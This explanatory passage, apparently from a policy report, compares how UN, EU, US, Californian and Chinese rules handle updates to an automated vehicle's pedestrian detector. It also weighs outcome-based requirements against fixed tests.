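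UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. They must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, monitor and report its performance on the road, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark.

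These three checks could each catch a different mistake with the detector. An auditor of the management system might ask who decides to release a retrained model and which results that person sees. An assessor of the safety case might ask whether the claim about pedestrians at night in rain still holds for the new version. If both missed the problem, monitoring might reveal it after release, perhaps through late braking. None of the three sets a limit such as 5%, so they all depend on the manufacturer having written a good one.

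The United Nations (2026) notified its members of R185 on 30 July. The regulation becomes binding six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object, and countries can also opt out individually. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was far too early for R185. GTR 26 needed only the vote to become an established global regulation, but it has no effect on a manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law.

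R185 is less settled on what counts as a significant change. As with other UN regulations, changes that affect the approved type go back to the authority. Adding freeways to the ODD should clearly qualify, since the safety case would need new claims about speed, closures and stopping. It is less clear whether routine retraining qualifies. The working group has listed "system updates and thresholds" for its second phase, along with the description of the ODD and end-to-end AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Its draft amendments are due by January 2029. If the group takes until then, manufacturers and authorities will have to work out their own thresholds for the regulation's first two years.

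An official guidance document should help, but the forum does not plan to adopt it until March 2027, after R185 is due to take effect. *Type Approval for ADS* (2026) looks for gaps between the approval rules and the other regulations that also determine whether an automated vehicle can operate.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities wouldn't have to reapprove each model update. That makes sense for a company that releases software every two weeks, because an authority could hardly keep up. But a company can follow a good process and still release a bad model, so if authorities give up reapproval, they should at least require companies to check every slice linked to a hazard during change control, and they should inspect a sample of actual releases.

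Japan's proposal on end-to-end systems lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding root causes after an accident. It calls for identifying the issues before deciding whether such systems need their own requirements. Until that is decided, an authority that asks for the error rate at night in rain may have no perception output to examine.

Regulators can also change definitions. At a May 2026 meeting described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others replied that the draft already lists animal behaviours in detail, and asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group agreed to explore the idea. If the group adopts a version of it, developers may have to revise their object classes and detection limits even though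 neither the car nor the road has changed.

### European rules and the AI Act

The European Commission (2022) had already set technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, including safety management and reporting once the vehicles are in use. A 2026 amendment adds specifications for automated valet parking. If the pedestrian detector belongs to a system that only assists a driver, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance, may apply instead. It has its own sections on monitoring, software identification and extensions of approval.

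The EU AI Act applies to the detector only indirectly. Its strict duties for high-risk AI, including rules on data quality and human oversight, do not apply directly to products covered by the main vehicle approval laws. These laws include *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) on vehicle approval and *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) on general safety. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld quote the Act's article on human oversight as an example of a legal duty. For a car's perception system, that article would bind the manufacturer only once the Commission had carried it over into a vehicle rule.

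This arrangement avoids two sets of approvals for one component. However, it also causes delay, because the Act's requirements on training data don't apply to cars until someone drafts equivalent requirements for them.

### Recall instead of approval

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale or an update before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. The manufacturer could therefore send the retrained detector to every car overnight. If it later determined that the additional missed pedestrians amounted to a safety defect, it would have to notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy. An over-the-air fix still counts as a recall, even if every car has it before the manufacturer files the recall report, as with Waymo's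 school bus update.

The advantage is that a company can correct a dangerous fault the same day it finds it. The drawback is that a bad release reaches the public before any outsider sees the evidence. A recall also depends on someone noticing the defect. The detector's errors at night in rain might not stand out in crash reports for months, especially if the fleet's overall record was improving.

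NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. In 2026, it asked to renew this programme for three years with changes that reduce the burden on companies, according to a copy of the NHTSA notice. It has also been cutting obsolete text from older standards. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 14 final rules that did this on 3 June. Commenters had told the agency that requirements for manual controls may hold back automated vehicles. Neither the crash reporting programme nor the rule changes create a check on retrained models.

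The GTR might eventually lead to a binding federal requirement to keep a safety case current. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a new GTR, or to give written reasons if it can't. So far, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters in the update include safety cases, roadworks and improvements after deployment, and comments are open until 31 July 2027. A binding requirement therefore looks some way off.

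California goes further for cars without a driver. A company needs a permit from the state's DMV to deploy them, and the permit specifies the conditions in which they may operate. The state therefore has a say when a company expands the ODD, and it can also withdraw permission for some conditions, as it did with the freeway ban of November 2026. The permit gives the DMV much less control over retraining. If a car gets a new detector but drives the same streets at the same speeds, the risk may change as much as it would on a new type of road, yet nothing the permit describes has changed.

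Since 2021, China's industry ministry has required manufacturers to get approval before adding or updating automated driving functions over the air. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. A second mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers automated driving and will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the country's rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions.

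Of these regulatory systems, China's has the strictest written rule on updates to a robotaxi's detector, because the company would need approval even if it considered the retraining minor. How much protection this gives depends on what the ministry examines.

### Outcomes or fixed tests?

R185 mainly regulates outcomes, requiring that the car pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent, careful human. A fixed test instead specifies the situation and the result, for example that a car at 40 km/h must stop for a dummy crossing the road at night.

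Outcome-based rules still apply when the manufacturer switches to an end-to-end model, fits a new camera or expands the ODD. They also cover roadworks and school buses without a separate test for each. But a fixed test is much easier to enforce, because the authority can see whether the car hits the dummy without reading a long safety case.

But a fixed test can miss a large drop in performance. Suppose the old release would hit the dummy in 1% of approaches and the retrained one in 5%. If the authority runs the test ten times and allows no collisions, the new release still passes 60% of the time. Under the same rule, with 59 runs, the new release would pass only 5% of the time, but the old one would fail 45% of the time. Developers can also tune a model to the test, so that a detector becomes very good at recognising dummies without improving at recognising people with umbrellas.

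Outcome-based rules have the opposite weakness, because what they require depends largely on who interprets them. In its draft guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the UN group treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. One company might compare its cars with human drivers in each kind of weather, while another might compare them only over a whole year. The second comparison could hide the detector's problem at night in rain.

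A September 2026 paper from the UK found more basic gaps in R185. Some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Authorities could probably fix this by redrafting, but until they do, a manufacturer may dispute whether it must provide particular evidence.

Monitoring could make outcomes easier to enforce if authorities agreed on what to measure. The European Commission tested some candidate measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and time to collision scored 0.832. These results are encouraging for judging how a whole car drives, but neither measure would show whether a pedestrian detector had got worse in the rain, so the manufacturer would still need indicators for individual claims.

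The two approaches work best together. Authorities could keep a small set of fixed tests for common situations and rerun them on new releases, varying the conditions so that developers can't tune for them. For everything else, they could require the manufacturer to include its own limits for the most hazardous slices in the approval documents, such as the 5% limit at night in rain. To relax that limit to 10%, the manufacturer would have to change the documents, which under R156 is already a reason to ask whether the approval still holds. If a detector exceeded the limit, the authority would have a clear violation to act on without having to choose the number itself.
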